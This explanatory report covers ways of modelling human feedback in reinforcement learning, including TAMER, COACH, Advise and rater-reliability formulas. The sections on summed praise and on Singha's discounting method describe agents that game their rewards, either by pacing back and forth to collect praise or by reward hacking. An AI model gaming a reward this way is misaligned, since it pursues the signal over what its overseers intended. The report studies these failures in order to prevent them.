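# Human feedback as fixed rewards or as right-or-wrong labels, and what each model loses

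## What it means to model human feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. A state is the situation the agent is in, an action is something it can do there, a reward is the number it receives afterwards, and a policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) illustrates these terms with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The state is the image on the screen, the actions are the moves available to the player, the reward comes from the game score, and the aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible. The same terms apply to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the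 state and the model's response as the action.

Unlike games, most tasks that people want done don't come with a score. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what a suitable reward function would be for a household robot or for a car in city traffic. Written rewards can also fail in use, and their examples include an agent that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, add that defining a valid reward is often as hard as solving the task, and that a true reward may not exist where quality is a matter of taste.

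People can often judge what they can neither specify nor do themselves, as a coach does with a professional athlete. So when a reward function is hard to specify, a rater, meaning anyone who gives feedback to a learning system, can supply the signal instead. In principle, the rater could replace the reward function entirely and score every action. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this impractical because it takes too much effort, the agent has to wait for each score, and people find it hard to give numbers consistently. The learning system therefore receives sparse feedback, and the designer has to decide what to infer from it about the behaviour.

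### Feedback as a probability

A feedback model is a mathematical assumption about how likely a rater is to give each possible response to a given behaviour. If x is the behaviour (a state with an action, or a prompt with an answer), i is the rater and f is the response, then the feedback model is P(f | x, i), the probability of f given x and i. A designer who leaves out human error has still chosen a feedback model, a strict one in which one response has probability 1 and all others have probability 0. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this error-free feedback is a special case.

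The simplest version treats feedback as a deterministic reward, the exact value of a fixed function:

f = r(x)

This form no longer includes the rater i, so it assumes that all raters respond the same way and that their response doesn't change from day to day. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) uses this form for one of its proofs and explicitly assumes that the human gives consistent reward.

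A second version treats feedback as a binary label. Let z(x) be 1 if the behaviour is correct and 0 if it is not. Then

P(f = z(x) | x, i) = C

where C, the consistency, is the probability that a label matches the truth. Setting C = 1 takes every label as true. Any lower value assumes that labels flip at the constant rate 1 − C, as in the Advise algorithm of 2013. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) contains a working example, in which a script scores each stretch of robot behaviour, turns the score into good or bad at a threshold, and flips the result with a fixed probability. Information disappears twice on the way. The threshold discards how far the score lay from the line, and the constant flip rate makes a mistake on an obvious case as likely as one on a borderline case. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) separates the two kinds of error for comparisons. One simulated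 rater errs mostly on close calls. Another flips easy and hard comparisons alike and so produces labels "that no reward function can explain".

In the third version accuracy varies continuously:

P(f = z(x) | x, i) = cᵢ(x)

Here cᵢ(x) can take any value from 0 to 1 for each rater and each item. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, give a formula for it:

cᵢ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢβₓ))

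αᵢ is the rater's skill and βₓ is the easiness of the item. A rater with α = 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1, and 55% of the time on a very hard one with β = 0.1. A rater with zero skill is right 50% of the time. A rater with negative skill reliably inverts the labels, perhaps after misreading the instructions, and these labels are useful once the learner flips them back.

Whitehill's group tested this on images. In a simulation with skilled and poor raters and a mix of easy and hard images, a majority vote mislabelled 11.2% of the images, a method that modelled only the raters' skill mislabelled 8.4%, and the full formula mislabelled 4.5%. In a second test, online workers sorted 160 real photographs into smiles of enjoyment and social smiles. The labels inferred from their answers agreed with expert coders 78% of the time, a modest gain over the 72% for a majority vote on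 the same answers.

Estimating raters' accuracies requires information or assumptions beyond the labels themselves. *CleanRM* (2026), a method for training on likes and clicks, adds a small set of labels known to be clean, because error rates that vary by item generally cannot be recovered from noisy labels alone. Whitehill's group managed without such a set because each photograph had about 22 labels and because they assumed in advance that most raters do better than chance. Some assumption of that kind is unavoidable, since the formula fits the data equally well if every true label and the sign of every rater's skill are reversed. Choices between two behaviours, usually modelled with the Bradley–Terry formula, raise the same difficulty. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a coefficient for how precisely each rater chooses, and estimating it requires a calibration task whose rewards are already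 known.

### Scale and reliability

The fineness of a feedback scale (how many different responses a rater can give) is separate from the reliability of the response (how closely it tracks what it should measure). Either can be high while the other is low. A 0-to-10 rating is finer than a thumbs-up, but it isn't necessarily more reliable.

The maximum information a response can carry may be well above the amount it does carry. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A 0-to-10 rating can carry at most about 3.5 bits, but it carries none if a bored rater fills it in at random. A thumbs up or down can carry at most 1 bit. If right and wrong answers are equally common, it carries 0.28 bits when the rater is correct 80% of the time and 0.71 bits when the rater is correct 95% of the time.

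A designer can take either kind of response as exact or as uncertain evidence, which gives four combinations:

| | Taken as exact | Accuracy modelled |
|---|---|---|
| **Rating from 0 to 10** | A 7 sets r(x) = 7 | A 7 places the perceived quality in a range, with some chance of error |
| **Thumbs up or down** | A thumbs-up makes the answer correct | A thumbs-up is right with an estimated probability, such as 0.8 |

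Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, provide a formula for the upper right cell. A behaviour has a hidden quality R(x), the rater perceives that quality with some random error, and a series of cutpoints ψ divides the range of perceived quality into ratings. The probability of rating k is

P(f = k | x) = F(ψₖ − R(x)) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R(x))

where F is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. The cutpoints describe how the rater uses the scale, and they need not be evenly spaced, so the step from 8 to 9 may be larger than the step from 5 to 6. The random error describes reliability. In this formula it is the same for every rater; letting it differ would take one more number per person.

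### One rater, four answers

Suppose one rater scores four answers from 0 to 10, then scores them again a week later without looking at the first scores. For the label version, a score of 5 or more counts as "right", and we assume C = 0.8.

| Answer | Two ratings | Fixed reward | Chance that it is right | Graded reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 9 | 9 | 94% | 9, variance 1.1 |
| 2 | 8, 4 | 6 | 50% | 6, variance 5.1 |
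| 3 | 6, 6 | 6 | 94% | 6, variance 1.1 |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 1.5 | 6% | 1.5, variance 1.3 |

Strictly, answers 2 and 4 contradict the fixed-reward model, since a function cannot return both 8 and 4 for the same input. In practice, a learner that minimises squared error learns the average score. This preserves the order of the answers and the distances between them, but it loses the rater's change of mind, so answers 2 and 3 get the same reward.

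Each label records only which side of the line a score fell on. Starting from even odds, two "right" labels put the probability that an answer is right at 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%. One "right" and one "wrong" label leave the odds even. The labels therefore preserve the disagreement over answer 2 but make answers 1 and 3 identical, although the rater scored them three points apart both times. With C = 1, the two labels for answer 2 would contradict each other.

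Graded reliability keeps an average and a spread for each answer. The variance estimated from two ratings is half their squared difference, which here gives 0, 8, 0 and 0.5. The zeros would imply that the rater is perfectly reliable on answers 1 and 3, based on a single repeat, so each variance in the table is moved halfway towards the average of the four. The halfway point is arbitrary, but some correction of this kind is normal with so little data. A learner that weights each score by the inverse of its variance then gives answer 3 nearly five times the weight of answer 2, and all four answers stay distinct.

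Even so, this measures only whether the rater is consistent. Someone who likes long answers will give a long, wrong answer a 9 both times. One rater's scores also can't show whether answer 2 was hard to judge or the rater was careless that day. In Whitehill's formula, skill and easiness appear only as a product, so separating them requires several raters to score the same items.

### What the response is about

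All three versions leave open what r(x) or z(x) stands for. In the four common readings, feedback may represent the immediate reward of an action, or its long-run value, which is the total reward expected from that action and everything after it. It may also represent the action's advantage, which is its long-run value minus what the agent's current policy would achieve on average. Or it may represent correctness, meaning whether the action is the one the rater had in mind.

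Suppose a rater watches an agent choose among three routes with long-run values of 2, 5 and 9, and the agent takes the one worth 5. If the feedback measures immediate reward, it may be slightly negative, since every step takes time. If it measures long-run value, it is 5. If it measures advantage over the agent's usual route, it is +3 when the agent usually takes the worst route and −4 when it usually takes the best. If it measures correctness, it is 0 whichever route the agent usually takes, because a better route was available.

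*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal, using a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). The dog behaved badly, acceptably or well for two rounds, depending on the group, and in the third round every dog took the same acceptable route. For the first step of that round, the mean feedback was 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after acceptable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour. Responses varied a good deal within each group, but the difference between the "bad" group and the other two was clear. Participants praised or punished the same action depending on what the dog had done before, which fits advantage and rules out any fixed function of the action alone. This is also a problem for the third version, because an algorithm that estimates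 reliability could mistake this shift for noise when the raters were responding sensibly to improvement.

Other experiments count against the immediate-reward reading. Two experiments with virtual animals in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* favoured a model in which people comment on an action over one in which they hand out rewards for the learner to maximise. Ho, Cushman and colleagues draw the same conclusion in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. The difference has practical effects. If a trainer praises each step towards the goal and ignores steps away from it, a dog that tries to maximise its total praise does better by pacing back and forth than by reaching the goal. MacGlashan and colleagues report that earlier researchers often encountered such loops when they used human feedback as reward.

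Specialists do not always agree on how a given system interprets feedback. TAMER, an early system, learns to predict a trainer's ratings. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) listed it under feedback as a reward function. Two years later, the same group's longer survey listed it under feedback as long-run value.

People may also respond without having any preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes responses that express a stable preference, responses that express a weak or passing one, and responses that people give because someone asked. Responses of the last kind have no true preference for a reliability score to measure them against.

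### Why the simple models appeal

Simple feedback is easy to collect. *CleanRM* notes that users click and press "like" while using a product, but few will stop to compare several answers. Simple feedback is also easy to optimise, because existing reinforcement learning algorithms can use a fixed reward directly, and a right-or-wrong label turns the problem into ordinary classification. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, argue that feedback models should vary with the person, the context and the stage of the interaction. They acknowledge that researchers use simple models mainly to keep learning tractable, and that more realistic models will probably make learning harder.

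The first version also has no parameters to estimate beyond the reward function itself, and the second has only one. Whitehill's formula has one for each rater and one for each item, or 180 for the 20 raters and 160 photographs of smiles. But according to *PEBS* (2026), a method for calibrating ratings person by person, leaving out the raters and pooling everyone's feedback yields a reward model that fits an average rater but no actual rater.

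Computing time does little to justify the simple versions, since Whitehill's group fitted their model to a million images in about ten minutes on a single processor core. The necessary data is harder to get. Estimating how accuracy varies requires several raters on the same item or a set of answers already known to be right, and a user who presses thumbs-up on a private conversation provides neither.

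## Feedback as a number to predict: the TAMER system

TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, learns a task from a person's ratings alone. Knox and Stone (2008) presented it as a way for people who can't program to teach an agent by watching it and reacting. Some earlier systems had added human feedback to a reward written in code and maximised the total. This is a form of reward shaping, which later served as a baseline for the Advise algorithm. TAMER has no coded reward. It fits a function H(s, a) that predicts the number a rater would give to action a in state s, then takes the action with the highest prediction. This implements the deterministic reward f = r(x), with r learned from samples of the person's ratings.

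### From button presses to a prediction

The rater watches the agent on a screen and has two keys, one for praise (+1) and one for punishment (−1). Several quick presses add up to a stronger rating. At each time step the program does four things:

1. It adds up the presses since the last step to get a number h.
2. If h is not 0, it compares h with its own prediction for the action just taken and calculates the error, h − H(s, a).
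3. It adjusts the prediction by a fraction of that error.
4. It predicts the rating for every action available in the new state and takes the action with the highest one.

In the original version the prediction is a weighted sum of features, H(s, a) = w · f(s, a), and step 3 changes the weights by

w ← w + α (h − H(s, a)) f(s, a)

where α is a small step size. For the game Tetris, the features describe how placing a piece changes the board, such as the column heights and the number of holes. A rating of one placement therefore also changes the predictions for similar placements that nobody has rated.

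This works when the rater has a second or more to react to each action. In faster tasks, several actions go by before the rater can press a key. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, handle this by assuming that each press refers to one recent step and that human reaction times follow a known distribution p. The credit for a step is the probability that the press referred to it:

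cᵢ = ∫ p(x) dx, taken from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ

Here step i began tᵢ seconds before the press and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it. In one of their tasks a step lasts 0.15 seconds, and they assume the delay is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. The most recent step then gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The program fits h to the features of these steps, weighted by their credit. So TAMER has a probabilistic model of the rater, but it covers only the timing of the response and takes the value as given.

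The agent does not plan for future ratings because, according to Knox and Stone, an attentive rater has already considered an action's consequences and so judges the action as a whole. Specialists have therefore classified TAMER in two ways. MacGlashan and colleagues note that the system learns H as if it were an immediate reward, but because the agent looks only one step ahead, the ratings can equally be read as long-run values under the best policy.

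The agent also never experiments at random. If it repeats a bad action, the rater punishes it until the predicted feedback for that action drops below the prediction for another, which the agent then tries. This fails when there is a good action the rater doesn't know about.

### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people, five with a background in AI and four with none in computer science, trained Tetris agents. Knox and Stone told them to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen minutes of training. After the trainers had done two practice runs, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines in their third game. A reinforcement learning system that learned from the game's own score needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Other methods eventually did far better, and a genetic algorithm reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because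 they thought their agent could not improve further.

The second task was Mountain Car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to build enough speed to climb one of them. Nineteen people trained agents. On average, these agents beat a standard algorithm tuned to learn within 3 attempts. They also beat a version tuned over 20 attempts for the first five attempts, then performed about equally. The agents trained by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than this second version.

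Both tasks are tiny by current standards, but the results showed that feedback from people without technical training could replace a coded reward and produce decent behaviour within minutes. Later work such as STEADY still trains TAMER agents. The gap between the best and worst raters matters more for this report, because H has no term for the quality of the rater.

### What an average leaves out

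TAMER's updates reduce the squared difference between prediction and rating. Minimising squared error amounts to assuming that

h = H(s, a) + ε

where ε is random noise with an average of zero and the same variance everywhere. In other words, there is one fixed target for each action, and a rating of an obvious blunder is as noisy as a rating of a borderline move. Under these assumptions the best estimate of H is the average rating.

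Suppose one action receives ten neutral ratings of 0, and another receives five ratings of +1 and five of −1. Both average 0, so H is the same for both. The rater is indifferent to the first action but cares about the second, and has either changed their mind about it, made mistakes, or seen a difference between situations that the features don't capture. It would be worth asking for more feedback on the second action, but hardly on the first. The variance distinguishes the two cases (0 against 1.1) and requires storing only one more number, but it doesn't show which of the three explanations is right.

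Silence causes a similar confusion. The early versions of TAMER skip any step where h = 0, because the rater may have looked away or may be satisfied and have stopped rating. An action that nobody has rated then keeps its starting value, which is also 0. The grid-world experiments in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) instead update the model at every step, so silence counts as a rating of 0. In the simplest case, with one weight per action and the experiments' step size of 0.2, an action's H falls from 1 to 0.33 after five silent repeats. If a rater stops because they are satisfied, the value learned from their praise therefore shrinks toward 0 as the action is repeated.

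Knox and Stone expected H to change, because people would raise their standards as the agent improved, so they chose a method that gives more weight to recent ratings. This lets H adjust to changing standards, but it also makes the result depend on the order of the ratings. With the same step size, and starting from 0, five ratings of +1 followed by five of −1 leave H at about −0.45, while the reverse order leaves it at about +0.45. Recent ratings have the same effect on H whether they come from a deliberate change of standards or a run of careless presses.

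In TAMER's defence, the agent needs only the ranking of the actions, so errors in H don't change its choice as long as the best action still ranks highest. An average of the feedback may well be enough when one attentive rater trains the agent on a simple game for fifteen minutes.

### When praise adds up

Ordinary reinforcement learning agents maximise the sum of future rewards. They multiply a reward that arrives n steps later by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. TAMER corresponds to γ = 0, which means that only the immediate reward counts. Designers who write a reward in code usually set γ to 0.9 or more, but this can fail badly when the rewards are human ratings.

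An agent is one step from its goal. The rater gives +1 for every step towards the goal, including the last, and nothing for a step away. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the task. If the agent instead steps away and back forever, it earns 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, which is worth γ / (1 − γ²), where γ is the discount factor.

| γ | Finish now | Pace back and forth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
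| 0.9 | 1 | 4.7 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 49.7 |
| 1 | 1 | no limit |

At γ = 0.99 the rater would have to rate the final step about 50 to make finishing worthwhile, and at γ = 1 no finite rating is high enough. Giving −1 for every step back would break the loop, but then the rater has to balance the sums of the ratings as well as judge the actions.

People don't naturally keep that balance. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, added up the ratings from 46 people who had trained Tetris or Mountain Car agents. They found that 45 had given more praise than punishment, including eight whose Tetris agents could not clear ten lines a game. They then gave the H functions learned from the 19 Mountain Car raters to an agent that maximised the sum. All 19 functions led to the worst possible performance at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. All 19 agents collected more predicted praise per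 attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, but did worse at the task.

These people had trained agents with γ = 0 and might have rated differently if they had seen the loops happen. A second experiment therefore had 42 online participants train agents in a 30-square maze, each using one of five settings of γ. Success still fell as γ rose, and 35 of the 42 resulting reward functions contained at least one loop with a positive total. Some participants adapted. At γ = 0.99 and above, most punished more than they praised, and one participant at γ = 0.9 complained that only the punishment key worked.

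A reliability score would not help here, because the rater in the worked example is perfectly consistent and judges every step correctly. The failure comes from adding up numbers that the rater meant as comments. Ho and colleagues found that people kept using feedback as comments even in experiments where they trained their learners interactively.

Setting γ to 0 avoids the loops, but the rater then has to teach every step, and the agent learns a route without learning where it leads. In their 2014 article, Knox and Stone instead tried sending the agent back to the start each time it reached the goal, so that finishing no longer ended the praise. Agents with γ = 0.99 now had the highest success rate, although the differences between the settings below 1 were not significant. These agents had also learned more about the goal itself. Of the 19 successful agents at γ = 0.99, 18 found the goal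 from all ten squares off the usual path, and 9 found it after the researchers had blocked that path. No agent with γ below 0.9 reached the goal with the path blocked. Success rates fell again when the agents used an algorithm that updates mainly the squares near the agent, as larger tasks require.

### The same action, a different rating

TAMER also assumes that a person's rating of an action doesn't depend on what the agent usually does. The virtual-dog experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues counts against this, because participants rated the same step differently depending on the dog's earlier behaviour.

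The participants, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace, had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Before starting, they learned whether their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and saw examples. A bad dog walked straight across the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted path. In the final round, every dog took the same detour as the alright dog. The paper does not give the number of participants.

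The median ratings of the detour's first step were 24 after bad behaviour, −23.5 after alright behaviour and −18 after good behaviour. The "bad" group differed significantly from the other two (p < 0.01 for both). The evidence that people praised the improved dog is weaker, because the "bad" group's ratings had a standard deviation of 22 and only just passed a one-sided test. Participants also knew in advance which kind of dog they had, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the behaviour they watched.

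If one rater saw a single dog improve from bad to good, TAMER would blend the early praise for the detour with the later punishment for it.

### COACH and feedback as advantage

MacGlashan's group proposed an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), which reads a rating as an advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the action's long-run value and V is the average for the current policy. In the earlier example, the three routes are worth 2, 5 and 9. If an agent divides its time equally between the last two, V is 7 and the best route has an advantage of +2. Once the agent takes the best route nine times out of ten, V is 8.6 and the advantage is 0.4. When it always takes the best route, the advantage is 0. So the model predicts that praise will fade as the learner improves. Earlier studies had observed this fading, although tired raters would produce the same pattern.

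COACH does not store a function H. Each rating f changes the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, θ stands for the parameters that determine it, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change them to make the action more likely. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the ratings equal the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. Random rating errors cancel out over time because only the average has to match. But the rater has to work out the agent's current policy by watching it.

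The researchers tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the program credited each button press to what the robot was doing six steps (0.198 seconds) earlier, with gradually less credit for the steps before that. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but failed on the two that combined earlier lessons.

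They traced TAMER's failures to how it treats weak praise, and built a scenario to show this. They first praised the robot with many rapid presses for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it with a single press, and it drove forward. Suppose the rapid presses had raised H for staying to 5, while H for driving forward was 3. TAMER treats a rating of 1 as evidence that staying is worth only 1, so it lowers its estimate, and the robot leaves once that estimate falls below 3. In COACH, any positive rating strengthens the action.

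This comparison involved one robot and one rater, a co-author who used the training techniques that COACH is designed for. The dog experiment doesn't fully support the advantage reading either. A dog that took the detour in all three rounds was doing what it always did, so the advantage of its first step was zero, yet participants gave that step an average of −18.3. They may have been punishing the lack of progress, or comparing the dog with the best path rather than with its own habits.

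COACH also does not solve the reliability problem. Five ratings of +1 and five of −1 for the same action produce changes that roughly cancel, so the policy ends up about where it would be after ten steps without feedback.

### Discounting rewards that raters disagree about

A recent method does keep track of the spread. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, addresses reward hacking, in which an agent finds behaviour that scores well on the reward it receives but badly on the true objective. The method lowers an action's score when the evidence for it is uncertain:

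J(s, a) = μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ))

Here μ is the action's estimated long-run value, averaged over five separate estimates, σₘ is the spread of those estimates, and σₕ is the spread of the ratings from three annotators. With the settings in the main experiments (λ = 2, α = β = 0.5), the formula reduces to μ / (1 + σₘ + σₕ). An action with an estimated value of 8 scores 8 if both spreads are zero and 4 if each is 0.5.

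Singha tested the method in three grid worlds and on two simulated walking robots, Hopper-v4 and Walker2d-v4. In the grid worlds, the goal is worth 10 points and trap squares give a misleading 4. In the smallest grid, measuring uncertainty helped little unless the agent also used it to choose actions. Ordinary Q-learning hit the trap 16.2 times on average in the final evaluation. Calculating the disagreement among annotators and among the value estimates, without discounting by either, reduced this only to 13.5. Discounting by annotator disagreement alone reduced it to 9, by disagreement among the value estimates alone to 4, and by both to about 0.

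Some of the results are inconsistent. For the largest grid, one table lists 10 trap visits in the last 100 episodes and another lists 274. The paper puts the gap between observed and true reward at 3.2, but the two returns it reports, 9.1 and −4.0, differ by 13.1. An agent that wandered for all 40 permitted steps without reaching the goal, at a penalty of 0.1 per step, would also get a return of −4.0.

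The three annotators are programs, not people, that add random noise to the true reward. For the robustness tests, Singha added a further 10%, 20% and 30% noise to the ratings. Singha reports almost no safety violations across this range, while the comparison methods got steadily worse. Tests like this are useful for measuring how much random error an algorithm tolerates, because the experimenter knows the true reward and controls the noise exactly, which is impossible with human raters.

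But the simulation also builds in the pattern of disagreement that the method depends on. The noisiest annotator has a standard deviation of 1.0 on trap squares and 0.2 everywhere else, so the annotators disagree most where the reward is misleading. If three people were all misled by the trap and gave it the same high rating, σₕ would be 0 and annotator disagreement would not lower the trap's score.

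The formula divides the average by the uncertainty, so an average of 0 stays 0, and five +1s with five −1s still score the same as ten neutral ratings. When the average is negative, uncertainty raises the score instead of lowering it, so an uncertain −4 can become −2 and overtake a certain −3. Singha proves that uncertainty lowers the score only for positive values.

Singha acknowledges that real feedback also reflects bias, fatigue and changing preferences, and that the method still needs testing with people. Collecting more ratings from the same people averages out random noise around a true reward, but it does not remove their tendency to praise too much or their habit of rating an action against the learner's past behaviour.

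## Feedback as a right-or-wrong label: the Advise algorithm

TAMER turns a person's reactions into a number for each action. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Advise algorithm, which keeps the reactions as labels. A person watches an agent learn a game and marks some of its actions "right" or "wrong", and Advise treats each mark as evidence about which action is best. Unlike a TAMER agent, an Advise agent also receives the game's own reward, so the labels only have to speed up its learning.

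L is the probability that the rater responds to an action at all, and C is the rater's consistency, as before. Griffith and colleagues assume that the rater knows the right answer and that errors occur between what the rater means and what the agent receives, as when someone presses the wrong key, so C does not measure the rater's confidence.

### From labels to a probability

Suppose a rater has marked one action "right" r times and "wrong" w times. If the action really is right, the probability of those labels is Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ. If it is wrong, the probability is (1 − C)ʳCʷ. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule divides the first of these by the sum of both. Most of the factors cancel, leaving only the difference Δ = r − w:

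P(right | labels) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones, Δ is 2, which gives a probability of 0.94 that the action is right if C is 0.8, but only 0.60 if C is 0.55. Reaching 0.94 when C is 0.55 takes 14 more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. At that accuracy, the lead grows on average by only one for every ten labels, so this takes about 140 labels.

An average of ratings is +1 whether two people have praised an action or twenty have. Advise distinguishes these cases because its probability that the action is right rises with each additional "right" label. But like TAMER's average, it gives the same result for evenly split labels as for no labels. With C = 0.8, twelve "right" labels and ten "wrong" ones also give the same probability, 0.94, as two "right" labels and no "wrong" ones. A rater with that C would split 22 labels so evenly less than 1% of the time.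 The split therefore strongly suggests that C is lower for this action, but Advise can't account for this because it keeps C fixed.

### One best action

The formula above judges each action separately, so several actions in the same state could be right. For their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assumed that the rater has exactly one best action in mind, which means that praise for one action counts against the others. The probability that action a is best is then proportional to

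C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

Removing the factors that all actions share leaves action a with a weight of (C / (1 − C))^Δ(a). Each net "right" label multiplies this weight by 4 if C is 0.8, and by 1.22 if C is 0.55.

The agent has its own opinion too. It learns by Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a bell curve of plausible long-run values for each action instead of a single estimate. Drawing many samples from these curves and counting how often each action comes out on top gives the probability that it is best. Advise multiplies this by the probability from the labels and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here is an invented example with three moves:

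| Move | Net labels Δ | Agent's own estimate | Combined, C = 0.8 | Combined, C = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +2 | 20% | 81.5% | 27.6% |
| Right | 0 | 70% | 17.8% | 64.8% |
| Up | −1 | 10% | 0.6% | 7.6% |

The same three or so labels reverse the agent's preference at C = 0.8 but barely shift it at C = 0.55. As the agent gains experience, its own estimate becomes more precise and the labels matter less. Multiplying the two estimates is correct if their errors are independent, though the agent's estimate is only approximate. Bayesian Q-learning tends to become certain too early, so the researchers had to hand-tune an extra setting to make it explore more.

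Advise does not add the labels to the sum of rewards, so an agent gains nothing by pacing back and forth to collect praise. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore classifies Advise as guidance that acts on the policy.

### How much one label carries

If "right" and "wrong" are equally likely beforehand, one label carries 1 − H(C) bits of information, where

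H(C) = −C log₂ C − (1 − C) log₂ (1 − C)

is the uncertainty that the rater's errors introduce.

| C | Bits per label |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.55 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 |

One label at C = 0.8 carries as much information as nearly 40 labels at C = 0.55. The information rises again as C falls below 0.5, provided the algorithm knows C. The formula then reverses the labels without any special rule, so two "right" labels at C = 0.2 give a 6% probability that the action is right.

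A right-or-wrong label carries the most information, one bit, when the action is equally likely to be right or wrong. If an agent has five possible actions and no idea which is best, each has a one-in-five chance of being best, and even a perfect rater's label on one of them carries only 0.72 bits. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) says Advise provides log₂ n bits per response when there are n possible actions, because it describes Advise as a method in which people recommend an action. In the original version, people only judge the action that the agent has just taken.

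Their own experiment, however, bears on C. Twenty students with no background in machine learning each helped an agent with the Mountain Car task. Ten answered yes or no to the agent's last action, and ten recommended left or right for the next one. All had heard the best strategy beforehand and had half a second to respond at each step. The students who judged actions were less accurate than those who recommended them, and responded about half as often. The groups were small, but the result suggests that C depends partly on the question, not only on the person answering it.

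### Pac-Man and Frogger

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on two small games. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two pellets on a 5-by-5 grid while avoiding one ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a 4-by-4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. Winning either game earned 500 points, losing subtracted 500, and each time step subtracted 1. The rater was a program that looked up the best move in a table the researchers had filled in by hand, and gave wrong labels at a chosen rate. Where several moves were equally good, the researchers took 10 points off all but one, so that the game satisfied Advise's assumption of a single best action.

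"Policy Shaping" compared Advise with three methods that turn "right" into a reward of +r and "wrong" into −r. Reward Shaping adds this reward to the game's own. Action Biasing leaves the game's reward unchanged and adds the feedback to an action's estimated value when the agent chooses. Control Sharing uses the feedback to choose the action some of the time, and less often as the feedback ages. The scores below are averages over 500 runs of 300 games each. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than one without feedback, and 1 is the maximum possible. In the ideal case, the rater labelled every action correctly. In the moderate case, the rater labelled half of the actions, with C = 0.8.

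| Method | Pac-Man, ideal | Frogger, ideal | Pac-Man, moderate | Frogger, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action Biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward Shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control Sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Advise clearly outperformed the other methods with perfect labels. In the moderate case, it did so again in Frogger but came third in Pac-Man. According to the researchers, Action Biasing gave the labels too much influence in Pac-Man, but labels were frequent enough to correct the resulting mistakes, so the agent benefited from the extra push towards the goal.

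Methods that use rewards require someone to choose r, a problem the table doesn't show. The researchers tried Action Biasing with r at 0, 500 and 1,000. In Pac-Man, a reward of 1,000 helped when C was 0.8 but pushed the agent far below the no-feedback baseline when C was 0.55, where the best choice was 0. Choosing r therefore meant implicitly estimating how reliable the feedback was. Reward Shaping was even more fragile. In Frogger, any reward above 1 could trap the agent in an endless loop, and in Pac-Man the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost arrived.

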